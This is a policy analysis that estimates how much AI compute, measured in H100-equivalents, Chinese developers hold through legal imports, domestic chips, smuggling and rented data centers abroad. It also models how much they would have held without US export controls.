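# Estimating the AI compute Chinese developers would have held without US export controls

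## What is being estimated, and which rules are imagined away

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it has revised the restrictions several times. Chinese AI developers hold much less computing power, or compute, than American ones. Analysts cannot directly measure how much of the difference comes from the restrictions, because nobody can observe the Chinese market that would have existed without them. They have to infer it from what Chinese firms bought before the rules, what those firms ordered when a rule was about to change, how much money those firms had, and how many chips manufacturers could have supplied. The estimate covers only the quantity of compute, not how good Chinese models are or whether the restrictions are wise.

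### Accelerators and the H100-equivalent

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for computer games. The core operations of an AI model reduce to multiplying matrices and vectors (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). A GPU does many of these multiplications at once, so it is far better suited to the work than a general-purpose processor. Developers use accelerators for training, which means setting a model's parameters using data, and for inference, which means running the finished model. The American firm Nvidia dominates the market. AMD is a smaller American rival, and Huawei designs the leading Chinese accelerators.

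AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks chip sales, therefore measures them in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by that of the Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. "8-bit" is the number format, and using fewer bits per number makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. "Dense" means that the rate excludes a speed-up some chips achieve when many of the numbers are zero. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100e.

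The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market in 2023, illustrates the conversion. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, the fastest chip in their data, had 23.6 times the processing performance of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. An H20 thus has 3.54 ÷ 23.6, or 0.15, of the performance of an H200. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and better memory. Both contain the same processor die, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The H200 therefore counts as 1.0 H100e and the H20 as 0.15, so 100,000 H20s make 15,000 H100e. IFP describes the H200 as "almost 6x" as powerful as the H20, which would put the H20 slightly higher, at about 0.17.

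The 3.54 for the B300 comes from the score used in the US rules, which Del Sozzo and colleagues adopted. The score multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits and takes the best result across formats. The B300 scores best at 4 bits, a format in which the H100 and H200 cannot calculate, so the 3.54 should not be read as its value in H100e. IFP puts the B300's 4-bit speed at three times its 8-bit speed, which makes its 4-bit score one and a half times its 8-bit score and its value at 8 bits about 2.4 H100e. IFP projected that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain between 21 and 49 times as much compute from chips made in 2026 as China would, depending on whether the newest American chips are counted at 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

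The unit's main flaw is that it ignores memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor. As IFP notes, processing speed usually limits training, but memory bandwidth usually limits inference, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters from memory. Nvidia severely cut the H20's processing speed but gave it a rated bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the standard H100. An H20 should therefore do slightly better than an H100 on a task limited only by bandwidth, yet it counts as 0.15 H100e in the totals. A Chinese fleet with many H20s is more useful for inference than its H100e total suggests, so an estimate in H100e of the compute China lost to the US rules overstates the loss for inference.

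Epoch AI began to address the problem in November 2026 by publishing an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most published estimates of Chinese compute predate the index, and H100e remains the only unit in which they can easily be compared.

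### The rules and the chips each left on sale

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. Its October 2022 rule applied to chips with both a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800 and a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800.

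Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same processors but a slower link between chips, at 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An H800 equals an H100 when measured in H100e, so for its first year the rule barely reduced the compute Chinese buyers could get per chip. The slower link made it harder to combine many chips in one training run, which H100e does not measure.

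BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the condition on links. A score of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under control, and chips with lower scores could also be controlled if they had enough performance per square millimeter. The A800 and H800 were no longer legal to sell to China. In November, Nvidia announced the H20 and two lesser chips, the L20 and L2. The H20 scores just under 2,400, the level at which a lower tier of the controls begins. It could keep its fast memory because the thresholds did not cover memory size or bandwidth, as Del Sozzo and colleagues observe. The same revision required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' overseas units. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS dates this requirement to November 17, 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

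In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales by requiring a licence, then reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308X on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese government raised security concerns about the H20 after Washington approved it.

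The administration relaxed the controls more substantially in December 2025, when it agreed to let approved customers buy the H200 in return for a 25% fee. Under the implementing rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, BIS reviews licence applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The rule covers chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a limit the earlier rules lacked. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export.

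Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A limited number reached China in August under import licences that the Chinese government grants case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

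In H100e, the best chip that Nvidia could legally sell to Chinese buyers has changed as follows:

| From | US rule | Best Nvidia chip open to China | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No general limit on accelerators | A100, with the H100 about to follow | 0.3, then 1.0 |
| October 2022 | Limit on fast chips with fast links | A800, then H800 | 0.3, then 1.0 |
| October 2023 | Limit on speed, whatever the link | H20 | 0.15 |
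| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Nothing at the H20's level | – |
| Summer 2025 | Approval of H20 sales | H20 | 0.15 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200 | 1.0 |

Throughout this period, Chinese firms could rent accelerators in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 largely ends that freedom. It is meant to treat remote access much like a shipment of chips, but it does not define renting compute as an export. Instead, under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips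 are going to a data center that will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from another law firm. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites press reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers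 to four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that a Chinese company may still build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. The rule is too recent to have affected any existing count of Chinese compute, but it will affect counts made in 2027.

### Two counterfactuals

An estimate of what China would have held "without export controls" must specify which rules it removes. Counterfactual A removes only the chip controls. From October 2022 on, Chinese firms may buy any accelerator that Nvidia or AMD sells, for use at home or abroad, in any quantity they can pay for and the makers can supply. The upstream controls, which limit China's ability to make its own accelerators, stay in place. They include a 2020 rule that bars chipmakers anywhere from using US technology to produce chips for Huawei without a licence, the restrictions on chipmaking tools, and the 2024 restrictions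 on high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside an accelerator's processor). In A, this memory still enters China inside finished accelerators, because the memory rule does not cover memory already packaged with a processor.

Counterfactual B also removes the upstream controls. Huawei could have kept ordering advanced chips from foreign foundries, and Chinese foundries could have bought the tools they have since lost access to. B also has to remove some Japanese and Dutch equipment controls, since the United States negotiated with both countries to align their controls with its own.

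A is much easier to estimate than B. Chinese firms were buying Nvidia's chips before the rules and continued to buy what remained legal, so their purchases provide a basis for extrapolation. Estimating B requires guessing how a whole industry would have developed from 2020 on. B also does not equal A plus the extra chips that Chinese factories would have made, because a firm that bought more from Huawei would have had less to spend on Nvidia chips.

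Some published totals mix the two cases, which is easy to do because a single rule often contains both kinds of control. The October 2022 package covered chipmaking equipment as well as accelerators. The November 2026 rule combines limits on data centers with tighter checks on foreign foundries that make advanced chips for Chinese designers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, can be left out of both counterfactuals because BIS never enforced it, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

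Realized holdings, the compute that Chinese firms actually own, include smuggled chips. If firms could have bought chips legally, they would have had little reason to smuggle them, so legal purchases would have replaced smuggled chips and the two should not be added together. Realized holdings exclude compute rented abroad. Some Chinese firms presumably rent because they cannot buy, and in A they would have owned part of what they now rent. The controls may therefore have reduced the compute that Chinese firms own by more than they reduced the compute that those firms use.

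### Dividing the shortfall

Let U stand for US holdings, R for China's realized holdings, and C for its counterfactual holdings, meaning what Chinese firms would have owned under A or B. Then

U − R = (U − C) + (C − R).

The left side is China's shortfall against the United States. The term C − R is the control effect, the compute that Chinese firms lack because of the rules. The term U − C is the gap that would have remained without the rules, due to capital and other causes. Chinese firms may have had less money to spend on data centers, expected less revenue from them, or been further back in the queue for scarce chips. The same division works when the benchmark is China's own growth trend from before 2022, with the trend value in place of U.

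This is arithmetic and holds for any value of C, so it cannot show by itself how much the controls mattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that American firms hold 100 units of compute and Chinese firms hold 10, and that Chinese firms would have held 35 under counterfactual A. The shortfall is 90, of which the controls account for 25 and other causes for 65. If C is actually 45, the controls account for 35 and other causes for 55. Each unit of error in C shifts one unit of the shortfall between the controls and other causes, so most of the work goes into estimating C.

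The share of the gap attributed to the controls also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the first version of the example, the controls explain 28% of the shortfall in units. But American firms hold ten times as much compute as Chinese firms, and that factor of ten is the product of 3.5 from the controls (35 over 10) and about 2.9 from everything else (100 over 35), so the controls are the larger cause when measured as a ratio. Both measures are valid, so readers can interpret a claim that the controls explain "most" or "little" of China's lag only if they know which measure it uses.

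The identity also uses actual US holdings, which might have been smaller without controls. IFP points out that when supply is tight, chips made for China compete with chips made for American buyers for the same memory, processor production and packaging. Additional Chinese purchases would then have narrowed the gap by reducing US holdings as well as raising Chinese ones, but the control effect includes only the change in Chinese holdings.

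The hardest part of determining C is accounting for Beijing's own policy. Chinese authorities have discouraged or blocked purchases of some chips that Washington allowed, including the H20. These limits may be a reaction to the US controls, meant to escape dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off. If so, they would have been weaker or absent without the controls, and the purchases they prevented count as part of the controls' effect. If Beijing would have imposed the limits anyway, C is lower, and the lost purchases should be attributed to causes unrelated to US rules.

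There is evidence for both readings. IFP expects Beijing to favor domestic chips through procurement mandates whatever Washington does, and the Congressional Research Service traces the national policy of building a leading semiconductor industry to 2014, eight years before the chip controls. The same report, however, describes antitrust terms from 2020, two years before the controls, under which Nvidia must let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. Chinese regulators were then trying to secure access to the product they later told firms to avoid. It is therefore hard to treat the recent limits as a simple continuation of the 2014 policy. An estimate of C should state how far it assumes Beijing would have limited purchases if the chips had been freely on sale.

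## How much compute Chinese developers actually have

Chinese developers buy foreign chips legally, buy smuggled ones, buy chips designed in China, and rent chips in data centers abroad. Rented chips are not part of realized holdings. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by Aqib Zakaria in the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, is the fullest public count of all four channels. It counts about 2.8 million H100e, of which Chinese firms owned 1.8 million and rented 1.0 million. The total describes roughly the end of 2025, when the smuggling figures end, though some smaller chipmakers' figures run only to June of that year.

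### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's sales data for both firms and Huawei, and relied largely on company reports for the smaller Chinese chip designers.

| Chip | Seller | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,000 | 38,000 |
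| H800 | Nvidia | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| MI250X and MI308X | AMD | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| All legal imports | | 1,966,000 | about 460,000 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | Nine firms | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |
| All Chinese-made chips | | 2,445,000 | about 904,000 |

The 90% range for legal imports is narrow, at 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100. Nvidia sold it worldwide, unlike its later China-only models, so analysts have to guess China's share.

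ChinaTalk's value for the AMD MI308X looks too high. It counts each chip as 0.66 H100e, but a chip that fast would score above 10,000 under the US rules, where the limit is 4,800. The MI308X therefore cannot be worth more than about 0.3 H100e. AMD sold so few that the correction lowers the legal total by less than 4%.

The range for Chinese-made chips is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, and Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the central figure. The speed of these chips is more uncertain than their number. ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910C as 0.77 H100e. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a similar figure, treating 300,000 of these chips as equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e. But both comparisons use rated speeds, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice. ChinaTalk's count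 also makes no deduction for burned-out chips of any make.

### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk estimates smuggled compute at 452,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. For 2024, it used a median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times and calculated the total each time. The median total was 312,000 H100e. News that US prosecutors had accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of servers had raised that median by 30%, from 240,000.

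Later the same month, Epoch AI published a more elaborate model in *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the same quantity in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain, which Epoch AI calls diversion, and then reach a user in China, which it calls resale. An estimate of either flow should therefore give the same total.

The diversion estimate starts from known cases. Let A be the compute in all alleged cases, c the share of it that really reached China, and d the share of all smuggling that comes to light. The total is then

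S = A × c ÷ d.

Prosecutors and journalists have described cases from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The cases involving Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e) account for nearly 90% of this compute. Epoch AI discounts these figures because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. For example, it counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and takes roughly another 20% off the total to allow for inaccurate reporting.

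The detection rate d, the share of smuggling that comes to light, widens the range more than anything else, because the model divides by it and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI sets the median at 25% and the 90% range at 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it uses detection rates of 25% and 33%. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged compute really reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. The model's own diversion estimate is close to these figures, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. A footnote gives the top of the detection range as 60% instead of 80%, which would raise the low end in this example to 250,000.

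The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. Following CNAS, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, and it widens the range to 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumes each seller handles 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when Washington had halted H20 sales. Epoch AI then scales the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

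Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, and gets a median of 660,000 H100e with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because an extreme draw from one estimate seldom coincides with an extreme draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. They are not entirely independent, since Epoch AI thinks some of the same chips likely appear in the evidence for both. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

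Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, and about half of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI counts 466,000 chips through 2025, compared with ChinaTalk's 378,000, and assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. For 2024, ChinaTalk's estimate is too high because it converted the CNAS chips at one H100e each, although CNAS had assumed that about a third of them were slower A100s. By Epoch AI's conversion, the CNAS median is 103,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own estimates are 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025.

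News since April could lower or raise the alleged total of smuggled chips. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia located about 86,000 of them in an audit, and Epoch AI's list includes the missing 50,000. Nvidia has since said that it found "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If none of the 50,000 went to China, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. Grunewald also cites a report by The Information, based on two people's accounts, that shipments worth at least $7.5 billion took about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than Epoch AI's whole list contains, though nobody has established how much the two overlap.

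Trade statistics offer a check on smuggling estimates that does not depend on detecting individual cases. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price implied by the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. If most of the gap consists of AI servers, this one route would account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, and totals near the bottom of its range would be less plausible.

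### Rented compute

Rented compute is the largest channel in ChinaTalk's count, at 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This figure also comes from a simulation, which uses the possible sizes of clusters built abroad for Chinese companies. The main one is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs and ByteDance uses, and the simulation also covers Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Zakaria added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, based on tender documents and press reports, then applied a multiplier for unreported deals. Because the inputs are possible sizes, the total may include capacity that was not yet running in April 2026.

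*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts China's rented compute between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is the world's cloud compute minus what American labs rent, so it measures how much Chinese use could go unnoticed. It is far larger than any figure in press reports. According to the article, the true figure is likely near 670,000 if those reports are accurate. Combined with ChinaTalk's estimate, this gives a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 million H100e for rented compute.

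The delay in sending data to distant data centers is a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese developers can use this compute for large training runs. In training, the delays that matter most are those between chips in the same cluster, and the distance to the developer's office has little effect. Data-center professionals told the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* that many Chinese AI firms train abroad and run the finished models at home, the reverse of what ChinaTalk expects (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, roughly "Risks are rising for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian compute"). The article also cites a market survey in which contracted data-center capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. That capacity serves customers of every nationality, but it is more than large enough for the estimates above.

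Much of the rented compute comes from recent Nvidia chips, whereas the fleet in China includes 1.5 million H20s and more than a million Huawei chips. Counting only the chips that Chinese developers actually hold therefore understates their capacity to train models more than their capacity to run them.

### The total and a check from demand

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the total. These figures are the sums of the four channels' low ends and high ends, which makes the range too wide. If the errors were independent, the chance of all four channels falling below their low ends would be 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. The errors are probably somewhat correlated, since a tighter ban encourages both smuggling and renting, but a proper 90% range would still be narrower.

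The day after this count appeared, ChinaTalk published Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which estimates how much compute Chinese AI needs. Corvino had not seen Zakaria's result but also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. He began with inference and estimated that all Chinese AI services together keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest item is business use of models through programming interfaces, at 50,000 H100e, which he based on OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers and an assumption that Chinese business demand is 40% of American demand. Since installed inference chips are busy only about 55% of the time, he divided 237,000 by 0.55 and got 431,000 H100e.

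For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He increased this by half to allow for under-reporting, then scaled it up to cover other developers, which gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months a year at 80% utilization supplies 2,336 hours, so the training fleet comes to 128,000 H100e. Inference and training together require about 558,000 H100e. He assumed that 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, so he divided by 0.2 to get a total of 2.8 million H100e. Assuming 10% instead gives 5.6 million, and 30% gives 1.9 million.

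The match with the supply count is therefore weak evidence. The workloads account for only 558,000 H100e, which Corvino multiplies by five based on an assumption about idle chips. The calculation also appears to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips that are unused for eight months a year. If 20% is the share of the fleet in use at a given moment, Corvino should have divided only the compute in use by 20%. That compute is 237,000 H100e for inference and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training, which would give a fleet of about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

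An official Chinese figure, if reported correctly, gives better support. A reader commenting on Zakaria's article cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). The comment does not give the number format. At 16 bits, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for owned chips, but at 8 bits it equals only 0.8 million.

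Epoch AI's smuggling report implies almost the same total for owned compute. It describes nearly 300,000 H100e as about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made domestically by the end of 2025, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those two channels. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives just under 1.9 million. The report also puts 660,000 H100e at about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world stock of about 22 million. China's share was therefore just over 5% without smuggled chips and between 8% and 9% with them. ChinaTalk's figure for the compute China can access, more than an eighth of the world's total, also includes what Chinese firms rent.

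### Estimates for the end of 2026

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese AI companies would have 4.6 million H100e at the end of the year. About 24% of this is rented abroad and about 22% is smuggled, according to a Korean news story, 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* ("46% of China's AI compute depends on Nvidia chips"). That makes 1.1 million H100e rented and 3.5 million owned, of which 1.0 million is smuggled and 2.5 million is bought legally or made in China.

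ServerNews' Russian account of the same estimates, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), dates the 4.6 million total to October, not December. At the estimated growth rate, the two-month difference is a few hundred thousand H100e, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Both accounts also report a projection of 8.8 million for the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented. The institute made this projection before the remote-access rule of November 2026, so the rented part is now doubtful.

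The 2.5 million H100e for legal and Chinese-made chips is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The comparable figure a year earlier was 1.2 to 1.4 million, so Chinese firms would have had to add at least 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November. David Feith of the Hudson Institute quotes another Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei, whose output depends on scarce memory and manufacturing capacity, was likely to make 62,000 to 160,000 B300e in 2026. At 2.4 H100e per B300e, that is 150,000 to 380,000 H100e. Smaller Chinese designers and other legal imports would have to supply the remaining 700,000 H100e or more. Either those sources grew very fast, or the October estimate starts from a larger stock than ChinaTalk and Epoch AI found. Owned compute at the end of 2026 could therefore be several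 hundred thousand H100e below 3.5 million.

The newest evidence on smuggling suggests a higher figure. In their December 2026 article for SemiAnalysis, Nanos and colleagues put the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. How much compute this represents depends on which chips they are. An H100 takes roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. A B200 takes perhaps 2 kilowatts but is worth 2.5 H100e, so the same power would run B200s worth 1.9 million H100e. Any mix of the two exceeds the Institute for Progress figure of 1.0 million.

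SemiAnalysis supports its claim with trade data. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. General-purpose servers explain part of the gap, but servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price only AI servers reach. Nanos and colleagues put the value at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. At the Supermicro price, that would be about 620,000 H100e in a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 480,000 for 2025. Adding the 620,000 to Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 through 2025 gives almost 1.3 million, which is within the range that 1.5 gigawatts implies. But the $11 billion may include ordinary servers, and a lower total would fit the October estimate just as well.

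### How far ahead the United States is

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from 5 to more than 40, mostly because they compare different things. A chip's owner, location and user can be in different countries. The cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, for example, is American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. Counting a million H100e as Chinese instead of American raises the Chinese total by half but hardly changes the American total.

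A ratio based on ownership best fits the definition of realized holdings. The five largest American cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 15.6 million of the world's 22 million H100e, or eight times what Chinese firms owned. Including other American owners would raise the ratio to about nine. If the million H100e that Chinese firms rent is counted as Chinese instead, the ratio for the five companies falls to about five.

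AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the US share of advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75% and China's at 15%. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares projections for 2027 of the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

| Source | Date | Comparison | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Advanced AI chips held | 5 |
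| RAND | May 2025 | All compute | about 10 |
| Calculated from Epoch AI's figures | End of 2025 | Compute owned, five US companies only | 8 |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | October 2026 | Compute for training | about 16 |
| Rhodium Group | 2027 (projected) | US installed base against all compute available to Chinese firms | 6, or 12 with strict enforcement |

Rhodium Group's two figures allow an indirect check on how much compute the channels supply. The ratio of American to Chinese compute doubles in its strict scenario, which shuts off smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraws the H200 licences. If the American total stays about the same, Chinese firms would lose half of their compute. That is close to the 46% that the Institute for Progress attributes to renting and smuggling, and to the "almost half" in Grunewald's estimate.

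The ratio of 16 for training is higher, probably because much of the Chinese fleet is poorly suited to large training runs. Corvino notes that Chinese developers need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training. The largest ratios compare a single year's production. Feith quotes figures of 6.89 million B300e, or about 16.5 million H100e, for American output in 2026, 43 to 111 times Huawei's. These ratios leave out everything Chinese firms bought in earlier years or get from abroad, so they indicate where the gap is heading, not how large it is now.

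### Owned and rented compute by year

The figures for the end of 2025 combine ChinaTalk's count with Epoch AI's, and the 2026 figures follow the Institute for Progress. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates for owned chips add up to outer limits of 1.1 million and 3.0 million H100e for 2025.

Only the smuggling figures for the end of 2024 come directly from a published estimate. The rest require splitting ChinaTalk's totals by date. Chinese firms had bought about 217,000 H100e of A100s, A800s, H800s and older AMD chips by then. Nvidia sold the H20 from early 2024 to April 2025, so if sales were steady, about 180,000 H100e of them were in China by the end of 2024. Huawei's two main chips entered production at the start of 2024, and output probably grew, so between a third and a half of the Chinese-made total may date from that year. The estimates of rented compute all describe a later period.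 Amounts are in millions of H100e.

| End of | Bought legally or made in China | Smuggled | Total owned | Rented abroad | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.7–0.85 | 0.1–0.16 | 0.8–1.0 | Below the 2025 level | ChinaTalk, divided by date; Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 1.2–1.4 | 0.45–0.66 | 1.8–2.0 | 0.7–1.0 | ChinaTalk; Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 2.5, possibly less | 1.0, possibly more | 3.5 | 1.1 | Institute for Progress, in 정 |

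## Extending the sales trend from before the controls

The simplest way to estimate counterfactual holdings is to assume that Chinese buyers would have kept the share of Nvidia's sales they had before the controls. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, so the only other inputs are China's earlier share and the price of a unit of compute. This method estimates counterfactual A, which removes only the chip controls.

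### The formula and its inputs

Let s be China's share, R Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware in a given year, and p the average price of one H100e in that year. Chinese firms would then have bought

C = Σ (s × R ÷ p),

where Σ means adding up the results for all years.

Nvidia's "Data Center" revenue is slightly too broad to serve as R because it includes cables and switches, which connect chips but add no H100e. Nvidia reports the "Compute" part separately. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its chip sales estimates, Compute made up 75% of Data Center revenue in fiscal 2023 (February 2022 to January 2023) and between 82% and 89% in later years.

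Nvidia's Data Center revenue was $15.0 billion in fiscal 2023 and $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it was $107.6 billion, about seven times as much as in all of fiscal 2023. Two quarters in the table below are approximations based on Nvidia's total revenue. The figure for the quarter to January 2026 is 90% of Nvidia's $65.0 billion forecast, which assumes that data centers' share of revenue was the same as in the quarter before. The figure for the quarter to April 2026 is calculated backward from the following quarter's revenue, which Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) gives as $96.2 billion, up 18% from the quarter before.

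The price per H100e, p, has fallen steeply as chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that an A100 cost $10,000 to $15,000. An A100 is worth about 0.32 H100e, so one H100e cost roughly $39,000 when bought as A100s. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024. A B200 costs $33,000 to $42,000 and is worth 2.5 H100e, so one H100e costs about $15,000. The B300 costs more and comes to about $18,000 per H100e. The prices in the table are rough averages for the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year outside China, and the last one is the B300's 2025 price carried forward.

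| Nvidia fiscal year | Data Center revenue | Compute revenue | Price per H100e | Sales in millions of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | $38,000 | 0.30 |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | $31,000 | 1.25 |
| 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | $26,000 | 3.93 |
| 2026 | about $190 billion | about $160 billion | $18,000 | 8.89 |
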